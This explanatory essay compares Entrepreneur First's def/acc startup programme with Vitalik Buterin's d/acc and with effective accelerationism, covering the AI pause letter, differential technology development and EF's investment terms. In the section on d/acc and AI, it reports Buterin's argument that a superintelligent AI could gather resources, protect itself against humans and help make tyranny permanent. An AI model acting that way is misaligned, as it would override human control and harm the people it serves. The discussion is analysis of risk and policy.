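# Entrepreneur First's def/acc compared with Vitalik Buterin's d/acc and with effective accelerationism

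## The dispute over AI speed from which d/acc and def/acc came

In May 2024, the London startup investor Entrepreneur First (EF) gave the name def/acc, short for "defensive acceleration", to a programme for founding companies that build protective technology. EF took the idea from d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin set out in November 2023. He argued for speeding up technology while favouring the kinds that help people defend themselves and that spread power. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Both names play on the older e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement whose members want people to develop technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), as fast as possible and trust markets to steer it.

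People on the other side of the dispute from e/acc want to slow or pause AI development. Many fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, before anyone knows how to control it. Buterin and EF took positions between these two camps.

### What e/acc's founders argue

A Twitter user called "Beff Jezos" announced effective accelerationism in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The user was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had opened the account while working at Google. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, Verdon said he punned on the name of Amazon's founder as cover, so that readers would connect the account with the wrong company. He now runs Extropic, a startup designing energy-efficient AI chips. The movement's name is a retort to effective altruism (EA), whose followers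 try to work out how to do the most good and often consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers.

The main text of e/acc doctrine is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous Twitter user, published on 10 July 2022. They write that life arose through "dissipative adaptation", an idea they take from the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings and maintain its own pattern. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy, roughly disorder. They treat evolution as a special case, since more copies of an organism use up energy faster, and intelligence as a quicker form of the same adaptation, because it lets an organism find patterns that lead to resources.

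These are factual claims, and part of the physics is solid. The two writers invoke a theorem that goes back to Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. According to the theorem, the probability that a process runs forwards, divided by the probability that it runs in reverse, is e^ΔS, where ΔS is the entropy produced, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Processes that produce a lot of entropy therefore almost never run backwards. But the theorem only compares a process with its own reversal. Ranking whole futures against each other would also require knowing how quickly matter can reach each of them and from what starting point, and the writers give neither. Their claim that the universe leans towards "greater and smarter civilizations" is a conjecture that starts from the theorem but goes far beyond it.

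The *Notes* then apply the argument to economics. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and under capitalism the resources tend to go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. "Capitalism is hence a form of intelligence," the *Notes* conclude, acknowledging that the philosopher Nick Land had written something similar. They call the limit of this process the "technocapital singularity". Whether a market counts as an intelligence is mostly a matter of definition, but the claim that competing firms find better uses for a new technology than any planner could is testable. Economists have good evidence for it where buyers and sellers bear the consequences of what they trade. The case is weaker where the damage falls on third parties, as it would with an engineered virus.

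The case against central control of AI follows from this picture of markets, and the founders give several separate reasons for it:

- Regulators predict the effects of their rules with crude models, while society is a chaotic system that they can observe only in part. Even total surveillance would not help much, because any model simple enough for humans to read would leave out too much.
- A hierarchy is fragile. Whoever corrupts the top controls everything below, and information decays on its way up.
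- Control reduces variety. Here the two writers cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. A society that permits fewer experiments therefore adapts more slowly, and in the long run loses to one that permits more.

All three are factual claims about how institutions behave, and the first two have plenty of history behind them. The third has an important gap when applied to AI. Fisher's result describes a population in which unfit variants die and the rest survive, so it doesn't cover an experiment that could kill the whole population. Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, raised a version of this objection with Verdon, saying that people worried about AI would accept as much variance as possible if someone kept the risk of a disaster for humanity very low. Verdon replied that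 this is impossible because breakthroughs come from the same extreme, unforeseeable events that a cautious regulator would suppress. If Verdon is right, people cannot choose the levels of safety and progress separately. Buterin's d/acc requires him to be at least partly wrong, because it assumes that people can identify protective technologies and speed up their development.

Jezos and bayeslord move from describing the world to making a value judgement when they write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" and to speed up a process that they say is already under way. Nothing in thermodynamics makes it good to capture more energy. A reader made this point in a comment on the post, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. This judgement leads the founders to write openly that the movement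 has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of them call themselves post-humanists, who expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms so that it can spread to the stars.

Verdon still held this view in 2026, when he told Manifold that suffering is not an objective quantity from the standpoint of physics and that free-energy capture is a better measure of a civilisation's progress. Physics can supply that measure, but the claim that anyone should maximise it is a moral premise, which most people would reject if the energy went to machines that had replaced them. Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" adds the prediction that those who hold back will lose out to those who don't. Even if the prediction is true, it gives no reason to welcome the result.

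His views on policy have shifted a little. He described his early persona as an "instrumental character" who took an extreme position to offset what he saw as a Bay Area consensus on AI danger. He now favours some balance between central and local control, with government adjusting one broad policy setting, much as the US Federal Reserve does, and companies deciding the rest. For now, though, he thinks "no regulation is best". The danger he stresses most is a wide gap in AI capability between one company or country and everyone else, which he would prevent by spreading open-source models and privately owned computing power. That worry brings him fairly close to Buterin. The two debated in 2026 on a podcast episode, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, whose show notes list open source and decentralisation among the topics, alongside whether anyone should slow AI down.

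### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave the movement an investor's backing and a much larger audience. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, names @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord first in a list of "patron saints". The phrase "techno-capital machine" appears in the manifesto, again with credit to Land, but not in the founders' *Notes*. Andreessen describes a loop in which specialisation and trade push prices down, lower prices leave buyers with money to spend, their spending creates demand for new products, and entrepreneurs hire people and machines to make them. He argues that technology speeds up this loop and that AI will speed it up further by adding intelligence, which he ranks with energy as one of the loop's two basic inputs.

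The loop describes fairly well how economies have grown since the eighteenth century, but the claim that it "never ends" is an extrapolation. Andreessen bases his case against central planning on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among the people closest to each transaction, out of any planner's reach. Andreessen also cites William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, and treats it as proof that innovation is philanthropic. But if inventors keep so little, investors may pass over the inventions whose benefits are spread most widely, which include many defences.

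Andreessen writes that "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented without the delay "a form of murder". The factual claim is plausible for medicine and road safety, where AI could find cures or prevent crashes. Calling those deaths murder is a strong moral judgement, because it equates failing to develop a cure with killing. Andreessen also counts the people whom a slower AI would fail to save but leaves out anyone whom a faster AI might harm, which is his opponents' whole case. He responds to them elsewhere by listing "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the Precautionary Principle among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

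Andreessen and Verdon want much the same policy for different reasons. Andreessen calls the techno-capital machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and hopes for a population of 50 billion people or more. Verdon's moral standard does not require humans to exist. A reader can therefore accept the manifesto's economics without accepting the cosmic ethics of the *Notes*, and Buterin's disagreement with e/acc is partly about that difference.

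### The case for a pause

Seven months before the manifesto, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the best-known argument for the other side. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories within days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records that Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, signed on 29 March. The count later passed 31,000.

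The signatories also argued from both facts and values. They said that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that labs were racing to build models that "not even their creators" could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether society should automate even fulfilling jobs, create minds that might one day replace people, or let machines flood its information channels with propaganda. They wrote that such decisions should not fall to "unelected tech leaders", and that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the stronger that confidence must be.

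The two camps disagree most over this rule. Andreessen objects that the Precautionary Principle would have stopped nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. The signatories reply, in effect, that some mistakes cannot be undone, and cite human cloning and the modification of inherited genes as technologies that society has held back before. Each side puts the burden of proof on the other. Evidence, for instance on how controllable AI systems are, could narrow the disagreement, but some of it is about whether moving too fast or too slowly would be the worse error.

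The letter asked labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It asked governments to speed up work over the same period on regulators, liability rules, the tracking of large computing clusters and public funding for safety research. Work on existing models could continue. No leading lab paused, and as Fortune noted, the letter contained no method for checking compliance. It also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" by a measurable quantity such as computing power, or explain why six months would be enough for so much work.

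Verdon objects to a pause on the same point. He told Manifold that even if the United States and China signed a deal to pause, both would carry on in secret because the gains are too large. Enforcing a pause would require control over "every ounce of compute" on Earth, and that much power would attract the people least fit to hold it. This argument is stronger than e/acc's thermodynamic ones because it does not depend on e/acc's values. It does depend on how much monitoring a pause would need. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are far easier to find than a hobbyist's computer. A cap on computing power is also the kind of single, coarse control that Verdon now says he can accept in principle.

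### Pause, slowdown and ban

People on both sides often confuse three different demands. One is a pause, which would halt the training of more powerful AI for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter was to last at least six months, with training expected to resume afterwards.

In a slowdown, developers keep training stronger models but at a lower rate. The signatories quoted an example from OpenAI, in which the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast the computing power used to create new models grows. They said the time for this had come, but they asked developers to stop training stronger models altogether.

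A ban makes prohibition the default, with no date for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 134,000 people have signed, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and there is strong public support. Because these conditions could end the ban, it resembles an open-ended pause, but it covers only one kind of system, whereas the 2023 letter covered all training beyond a given level. Andreessen's "any deceleration" includes all three demands, which obscures intermediate positions, such as rejecting a ban but still wanting the means to slow down in an emergency.

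### From the letter to def/acc

The events that led to d/acc and def/acc took fourteen months.

- 22 March 2023: the date on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. News of it spread a week later.
- 16 October 2023: Andreessen publishes his manifesto.
- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threaten to leave, and within five days the company announces his return. Many onlookers took the affair for a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. The split was never that clean: as Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* points out, effective altruists often push for a slower timeline but want to develop AI all the same.
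- 27 November 2023: Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, publishes the essay "My techno-optimism". He shares Andreessen's view that technology has mostly been good for people, objects to treating all of it alike, and proposes d/acc.
- 20 May 2024: EF, which backs individuals before they have a company or even a co-founder, announces its def/acc programme. Its co-founder Matt Clifford had helped to organise the British government's AI Safety Summit the previous November.

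## How Buterin's d/acc chooses which technologies to speed up

In "My techno-optimism", Buterin argues that people have to choose the direction in which technology develops, because companies that simply maximise profit will not arrive at the right one.

### From life expectancy to AI

Buterin starts with a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips in a steep rise. Better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure outweighed all of these disasters, in poor countries as well as rich ones. He concludes that delaying progress by even a decade would do great harm, and that slowing a single sector is risky because sectors depend on one another. The chart is good evidence about the last century's technologies but weak evidence about the risk of a disaster that nobody survives, because no society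 that had suffered one could draw such a chart.

Buterin then looks at how people repaired damage done by technology. London's air is far cleaner than it was in the Great Smog of 1952. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. Buterin writes that new technology often fixes problems that older technology caused, but only when people set out to make that happen. He credits "intentional action" rather than Andreessen's "techno-capital machine".

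Solar power is Buterin's best example. Anders Sandberg reports in *Differential Technology Development* that the price of a solar module falls by about 20% each time total shipments double. Ten doublings cut the price to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting level, so early buyers who overpay make panels cheaper for everyone later. The ozone case supports accelerationism less well, because governments also had to restrict the chemicals doing the damage. Michael Nielsen makes this point in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) with asbestos, leaded products and DDT, where progress meant giving up a technology.

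Buterin is generally optimistic about technology, but he makes an exception for AI. He thinks it may be a new kind of mind, and that the best comparison is with humans overtaking monkeys. People who call AI just another technology compare it with the printing press or the telephone, whose critics turned out to be wrong. Buterin argues that almost any goal would give a superintelligent system reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and that humans could get in the way of both. He admits that this is speculative, and in 2023 he put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at about 10%.

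He also fears that AI could make tyranny permanent. Rulers have always been limited by distance, by how much they could pay attention to, and by their need for soldiers, who might refuse an order. AI can analyze surveillance data continuously, and robot armies would not refuse orders. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin described how the Russian authorities let protests go ahead, identify the participants by facial recognition and arrest them days or weeks later. This example shows that AI can strengthen an existing regime. It is a guess that AI could keep one in power forever, but the stakes are high enough to take the possibility seriously.

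### The sorting rule and its four domains

An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous AI could itself become tyrannical, so Buterin wanted a way to reduce risk that did not give a small group "extreme and opaque power". His rule is to speed up technologies that tip the offence-defence balance towards defence, which means they make protecting oneself easier relative to attacking others. He defines an attack broadly, as any act against other people's interests that they feel they must respond to.

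The four meanings of the "d" make the rule more specific. Defence means that people should speed up defensive technologies, and decentralisation means that they should be able to protect themselves without depending on a large central body. Democracy covers tools that help groups make decisions together, such as pol.is, which finds points of agreement between opposing camps. Differential means that some technologies should advance faster than others.

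Buterin divides defensive technology into four domains. He splits the physical world by scale, and the digital world by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

- Large-scale physical defence includes missile shields, but he thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure more. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped to keep Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion.
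- Biological defence covers protection against disease. Air filters in every building would remove viruses whether or not anyone knew that an outbreak had begun.
- Cyber defence deals with clear attacks, such as hacking. With a zero-knowledge proof, a person can prove one fact while hiding everything else, for instance that they are a citizen of some country without revealing which citizen. A website could use this to block armies of fake accounts without learning who its visitors are.
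- Information defence deals with scams and falsehoods, where people disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) through which users attach corrections to posts.

Community Notes shows how a defence can work without a central judge of truth. The algorithm estimates two numbers for each note, helpfulness and polarity, and two for each user, friendliness and polarity. It predicts a vote roughly as the note's helpfulness plus the user's friendliness plus the product of the two polarities. The last term accounts for people voting for their own side, so a note scores high on helpfulness only if people who usually disagree with each other like it. Buterin checked the top notes and found mostly plain factual corrections. However, early in the war in Gaza, some notes appeared a day after the false posts had spread, and users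 suspect that Russian accounts vote in large numbers to remove notes about Ukraine.

### Why easy defence protects freedom

Buterin also argues that free and decentralised societies do better where defence is easy. He gives the example of Switzerland, where cantons hold much of the power, voters settle major questions by referendum, and mountains have helped to keep invaders out. Mountains also protected Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where the anthropologist James C. Scott described societies living without a state. On the flat Eurasian steppe, by contrast, people had to conquer or be conquered. Where attack is easy, Buterin expects a period of war that ends with rule by the strongest.

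Buterin also argues that defensive technology helps in everyday life by reducing the need to punish people. Secure computers give governments less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and faster vaccines leave less reason to police those who spread a disease. The argument came from an experiment with Gitcoin Grants, a scheme for funding projects around Ethereum, in which he proposed letting donors pay to reduce the money a project received. Many people hated the idea, and he concluded that groups without a central authority are much better at rewarding good things than at punishing bad ones.

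The everyday argument is the more convincing of the two, because a handful of mountain societies cannot establish a general law. Defence alone does not protect freedom, and it matters who holds it. Castles were excellent defences, and they helped feudal lords rule the people around them. Buterin concedes this in his sequel, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), where he says he wants defence like Switzerland's and not like that of "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism".

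### Dropping one part at a time

In the sequel, Buterin explains why d/acc needs all its parts by removing them one at a time.

Without defence, d/acc would be a decentralised e/acc. Spreading technology widely may stop one faction from ruling the world, but if attack is still easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe. Sooner or later someone may offer to protect them and then never give up power. Spreading AI widely also does not stop AI systems from displacing humans altogether.

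Without decentralisation, people get safety through central control. Buterin cites an extreme scenario in which everyone wears a tag that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to check. He objects that the central authority can itself be the danger. Governments funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which may have caused the Covid pandemic, though the origin of Covid is still disputed. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, which shows that one mistaken authority can mislead people worldwide.

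Without acceleration, people try to stay safe by holding technology back. Buterin objects that they lose the benefits, and that whoever cheats on the restrictions gets ahead. He grants that restraint has worked for nuclear weapons so far, but says it "cannot work forever". The last of these three arguments is the weakest, because a delay only has to last until the defences are ready, and in the same essay he describes a way to delay by one or two years.

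### The 2042 pandemic

Buterin illustrates the complete idea with a story set in 2042, in which a new virus reaches the reader's city a day after scientists sequenced it. Simulations suggest it could have been five times worse than Covid under the conditions of the early 2020s, but several technologies, each with a separate job, help eliminate it within two months.

| Job | Technology in the story |
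|---|---|
| Catch outbreaks early | Wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis of social media, which stopped the previous two potential pandemics |
| Judge the danger | Prediction markets, where traders put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60% |
| Find the virus nearby | A pocket tester, already updated for the new virus, that needs one breath or 15 minutes of indoor air |
| Slow the spread automatically | Air filters and ventilation |
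| Guide people at high risk | An AI assistant on the user's own device that recommends venues with safe air |
| Keep shared health data private | Zero-knowledge proofs, and differential privacy, which hides individuals by adding random noise |
| Immunise people | Open-source vaccine instructions that any modern medical facility can follow within weeks |

In the story, about 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive. This is enough that each case infects fewer than one other person on average, without anyone ordering a lockdown.

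If those 60% stopped passing on the virus completely, each case would infect 40% as many people as before. For the outbreak to shrink, each case must infect fewer than one other person, so the filters would first have to cut the number to below 2.5 (0.4 × 2.5 = 1). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin guessed that filters might halve the spread of a virus or do somewhat better. If they halve it, the plan works for a virus that would otherwise pass from each case to fewer than five people. He also imagined a plague that passes to 18. Filters would reduce that to 9, and masks and staying at home would reduce it further to 3.6. The 2042 defences would therefore slow such a plague and leave more time for vaccination, but the outbreak would keep growing until enough people had the vaccine.

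### Where he agrees with e/acc

Buterin tells e/acc's supporters that d/acc is a more selective "subspecies" of their view. Like them, he thinks the US Food and Drug Administration is far too slow to approve medicines. He says bioethicists give more weight to 20 deaths in a failed trial than to 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment. He also cites the slow approval of Covid tests and malaria vaccines.

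Calling d/acc a "subspecies" of e/acc makes the two positions sound closer than they are. D/acc tries to steer technology by choosing what to speed up, but e/acc's founders say nobody can predict a technology's effects well enough to do that. Buterin also distrusts e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology, which he thinks depends on the dominant power always being on the right side. He calls humans "the brightest star" in the known universe and wants them to stay in charge of their future, whereas Verdon's measure of progress would allow machines to replace them.

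### The older idea behind d/acc

The rule has an older name, differential technology development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who urged people to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. Buterin cites a later version from Oxford, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which advises governments and funders to treat technologies as a portfolio and change the order in which they arrive.

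The Oxford researchers want three kinds of risk-reducing technology to be developed first. Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies limit its harm from outside, and substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar power can for coal. Buterin concentrates on defence. The online essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* points out that he also emphasises speeding up defence more than slowing down offence, while Bostrom and the Oxford group wanted both.

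Buterin's main addition is the condition about power. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the risk-reducing technologies that people should pursue vigorously. Someone applying d/acc would reject most surveillance, no matter how many attacks it prevented, because it gives more power to whoever is watching.

Sandberg, who co-wrote the Oxford paper, gives a reason to favour speeding up defences over slowing down dangerous technologies. A ban on a dangerous technology fails if a single developer wrongly decides to go ahead. If each of 20 independent developers has a 5% chance of that mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. By contrast, a useful defence needs only one willing funder. But the same arithmetic applies to funders, any one of whom could mistake a dangerous technology for a defence, so the argument depends heavily on whether people can tell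 the two apart.

### Technologies that serve both attack and defence

Nielsen doubts that technologies can be sorted into defensive and offensive, and gives five test cases. A country can keep nuclear weapons to deter an attack by threatening retaliation, but can also use them to start one. A missile shield protects people, but it also weakens the enemy's ability to retaliate, which may tempt the shield's owner to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces could help humans keep up with AI or let a company influence their thoughts. Geoengineering could cool the planet or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Even a vaccine can become a weapon if one group withholds it from another. Nielsen found that well-informed people often called a technology "obviously" defensive while others thought it obviously offensive.

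Buterin anticipated this problem. He compares "defence" with "freedom", a word people find useful even though they argue about whether high taxes reduce or increase it. He says unclear cases are a reason to understand the principle better, not to drop it. That is a fair answer for geoengineering, but it works less well for brain-computer interfaces because they are central to his own plan for superintelligence.

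In the sequel, Buterin proposes a better test, which is whether a tool is naturally more effective for building and protecting than for destroying, without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge. An air filter passes easily. A vaccine that any clinic can make from published instructions also passes, because nobody can withhold it. Decentralisation thus answers one of Nielsen's cases. A missile shield that only a superpower can afford fails, because its value to everyone else depends on the owner's intentions.

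Even a good test will not stop people from misusing the d/acc label. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, about 10% of the result is people changing what they do and 90% is people redescribing what they were already doing. He said every ideology has this problem, but it is a particular problem for d/acc because almost any AI company can describe its product as a defence.

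AI itself may be the hardest technology to classify. Wiblin raised computer scientist Wei Dai's argument that AI will speed up research in every field, and that a single field in which attack beats defence could be enough to end humanity. Buterin answered that strong defences in one area can make up for weak ones in another, as happened after cannons made castles useless. He also expects defenders to win in computer security eventually, because developers could run a perfect bug-finding AI on their code before releasing it. Wiblin pointed out that nobody can patch the human body that way. Buterin's optimism about software therefore doesn't fully carry over to biology, though filters and protective equipment can keep viruses away from people.

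Nielsen praises Buterin for valuing safety, growth and fairness without reducing everything to one of them. Nielsen's main worry is "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist. If they don't, he finds d/acc very sensible. If they do, he thinks the only protection is for nobody to discover them, and faster research on defences might lead someone to one by accident. He also asks who will pay for safety, since it benefits many people who never buy it, and finds no answer in Buterin's essay.

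### Three routes for superintelligence

Buterin admits that the four domains leave out the hardest problem, superintelligence. He considers three ways to reach it.

On the first, a single international body would build the most advanced AI and stop everyone else from doing so. It could shut down a dangerous system, and rival countries would have less reason to race. Buterin cites his own Twitter polls in doubting that people would trust any institution with that much power. He also fears that the body would become a world government that nobody could remove. He suggested to Wiblin that people who like the idea should imagine the job going to a major government picked at random.

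The second is to let many countries, companies and individuals build rival AIs, so that none can dominate. Buterin thinks this balance would be unstable. If every AI's capability grows exponentially at the same rate, a system with a 10% lead keeps a 10% lead. But if AIs improve themselves, growth could be faster than exponential. Suppose each system's rate of growth is proportional to the square of its capability, so that a system starting at x reaches x/(1 − xt) at time t. Two systems that start at 1.1 and 1.0 reach 110 and 10 by t = 0.9, so the leader goes from 10% ahead to 11 times as capable.

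Buterin also learned from Ethereum that balance takes work. Its community needed a deliberate campaign to cut the share of the network running Prysm, then the dominant software, from over 70% to under 45%. Nielsen shares the doubt, noting that a few winners usually take most of an information market. But the conclusion depends on growth being that steep. If progress slows as systems improve, or if rivals can quickly copy the leader, many AIs could stay roughly level. Buterin also objects that, even then, humans might be little more than the AIs' pets.

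Buterin prefers the third route, in which humans merge with AI. In the sequel's plan, developers first build AI as a tool that people direct, rather than an agent that acts on its own. They then tighten the link with virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces. In the final stage, superintelligence closely combines human and machine, possibly including minds uploaded to computers. Buterin argues that human feedback at every step would make an AI less likely to do something its users never wanted. The plan also gives engineers something to build, whereas many AI safety advocates only tell them to stop.

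Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners that he suspects the plan to combine humans with AI through brain-computer interfaces won't work. He said dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, well before the interfaces are ready. He also compared the plan to building a fast aircraft around a bird, which would only slow the aircraft down. He argued that companies and armies under pressure to compete would drop the human part, so the plan would require a ban on AI that works alone.

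Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify and intelligence is not. Much of human intelligence evolved for politics and for dealing with other people, and developers already draw on it by training AI on enormous amounts of human writing and video. This shows that human knowledge is useful for making AI, but not that a finished AI would work better with a human attached, and Buterin conceded that competition might eventually remove the human part. He had used much the same argument in "My techno-optimism" against keeping superintelligent machines under human orders, writing that societies whose people "take a back seat" would outperform those that insist on control. Unless merged minds can match AI working alone, that argument also counts against merging humans with AI, the route he prefers.

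## How Entrepreneur First turned the idea into a startup programme

In November 2023 Nielsen asked who would pay for the protective technologies Buterin wanted, and found no answer in Buterin's essay. Six months later EF's co-founder Matt Clifford gave a partial answer, which was that investors would pay in return for shares in companies that sold the protection.

### Clifford's case for the shield

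Clifford came to the idea after working for the British government. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) writes that in 2023 he advised on the creation of the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. He then took a sabbatical to help lead the negotiations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Back at EF, he considered how he could help AI turn out well from the private sector, and decided to help people found defensive companies.

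He defines def/acc as building technology that protects people from the biggest threats they face, including pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war. The definition rests on a factual claim that "the most powerful solution to technological risk is often more technology". The word "often" makes this a modest claim. Solar power supports it, but repairing the ozone layer also required restrictions.

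Clifford sees two broad responses to a dangerous technology. People can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences. He chooses to build defences but doesn't argue against bans or regulation. He writes that technology alone won't save us, but that better defences are "close to a free lunch" whatever one thinks of regulation or popular movements.

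He recommends the essays by Buterin and Nielsen but mentions neither e/acc nor a pause. This helps with recruiting, because an engineer who signed the pause letter and one who admires Andreessen could both apply without changing their minds. However, the spear and shield metaphor has no obvious place for what the Oxford researchers call safety technology, such as the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. These locks make the weapon itself safer, and much research on controlling AI similarly aims to make the AI itself safer.

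Clifford puts five questions to founders:

- What would help people live well alongside enormous numbers of capable AI agents, perhaps billions?
- What could governments use against terrorists and others who may become much better at attacking computers?
- How can people keep a shared sense of reality amid hostile information? He suggests "Community notes for everything".
- What could preserve or increase human agency once AI is powerful?
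- What would prevent, detect or limit another pandemic, natural or engineered?

Clifford's questions about computer attacks, hostile information and pandemics match three of Buterin's four domains. Clifford asks nothing about the fourth, resilient infrastructure, such as food or power supplies that would survive a war, though Buterin thinks people underrate it. The questions about AI agents and human agency address the problem that Buterin's domains leave out.

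### The terms of the investment

For the first 12 weeks, EF pays participants a living stipend while they look for a co-founder and an idea. In exchange, it gets an option to invest. If EF invests, it pays $125,000 for 8% of the company, which values the company at about $1.56 million (125,000 ÷ 0.08). EF then works with the founders for another 12 weeks, until they are ready to look for their first large outside investment.

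The company receives another $125,000 through an MFN SAFE. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. MFN, or "most favoured nation", means that if the company later offers another SAFE investor better terms, EF can have them too. If a later SAFE valued the company at $10 million, EF's second $125,000 would buy 1.25%, giving it about 9.25% in total before new shares dilute its stake.

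Those were EF's ordinary terms. For def/acc, Clifford ran the programme himself and promised to advise every team. He also considered a few teams that already had a company and offered them the investment at the start. His outside advisers included Kate Bingham, who had chaired the UK's Vaccine Taskforce, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners that Buterin's essay had inspired the programme, and EF extended the deadline for people who applied after hearing the interview.

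The terms limit which defences EF can afford to back. Suppose it puts $250,000 into each of ten companies, nine of them fail, and later investors dilute its stake in the survivor to about 4.6%. The survivor would have to be worth roughly $54 million for EF to recover its $2.5 million, not counting what it spends on stipends and salaries. A defence that could never support a company of that size is a bad investment for EF, even if it could save many lives.

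### What Clifford kept and what he left out

Clifford keeps Buterin's view that people should choose the direction of technology, and that they should choose defence. Like Buterin, he would rather give engineers something to build than tell them to stop. The phrase "defensive acceleration" is also Buterin's, from 2023, but it is unclear who first shortened it to "def/acc". On his website, Clifford writes of the programme "which I call def/acc", without saying that he coined the name.

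His definition leaves out decentralisation and democracy. A surveillance network that caught people making viruses would protect the public from one of the threats he lists, so it would count as def/acc. But it would not count as Buterin's d/acc if it gave a government lasting power over everyone it watched.

Clifford cares about who holds power, as his question about human agency shows, and Community Notes works without a central judge. Microsoft, which supplied the cohort with cloud computing, went further and listed "the preservation of democratic values and open institutions" among the benefits it expected from the startups. But these are hopes about what the companies will achieve, and Clifford did not make them conditions of investment. Buterin often cites Balvi, a fund for work on airborne diseases that began with a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021. Balvi does set such a condition,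 funding only open-source projects.

Microsoft, the cohort's exclusive cloud partner, offered startups up to $350,000 in computing credits, more than EF's whole cash investment. That is a good deal for a new company that needs to train AI models, but it shows how easily a defensive company can come to depend on a central supplier that could shut down its defences.

In *d/acc*, Buterin criticises defence without decentralisation, and his extreme example is compulsory surveillance. He thinks people usually overlook a milder form, in which closed-source norms let makers of vaccines and food resist public scrutiny. He doesn't mention EF there, so applying the criticism to def/acc is an inference.

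The extreme version does not fit def/acc, because Clifford never asks for central control. The milder version would fit a def/acc company that sold a secret product to a government, but not one that published its designs and let anyone run them. Both companies meet Clifford's definition, so def/acc is the broader category. A d/acc project would qualify for his programme if it could earn enough, but many def/acc companies would fail Buterin's test.

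### Missile defence and government customers

Clifford's most vivid example of a shield is missile defence. He recommends Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, in which the war begins with a single North Korean missile aimed at Washington, and remarks that with better missile defence the book would end happily after a few pages. This is plausible for one missile but much less so for a full-scale attack. If a shield stopped each warhead 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would stop all of 100 warheads only about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). Missile defence also has the dual-use problem that Nielsen raised, since it can make its owner more willing to strike first.

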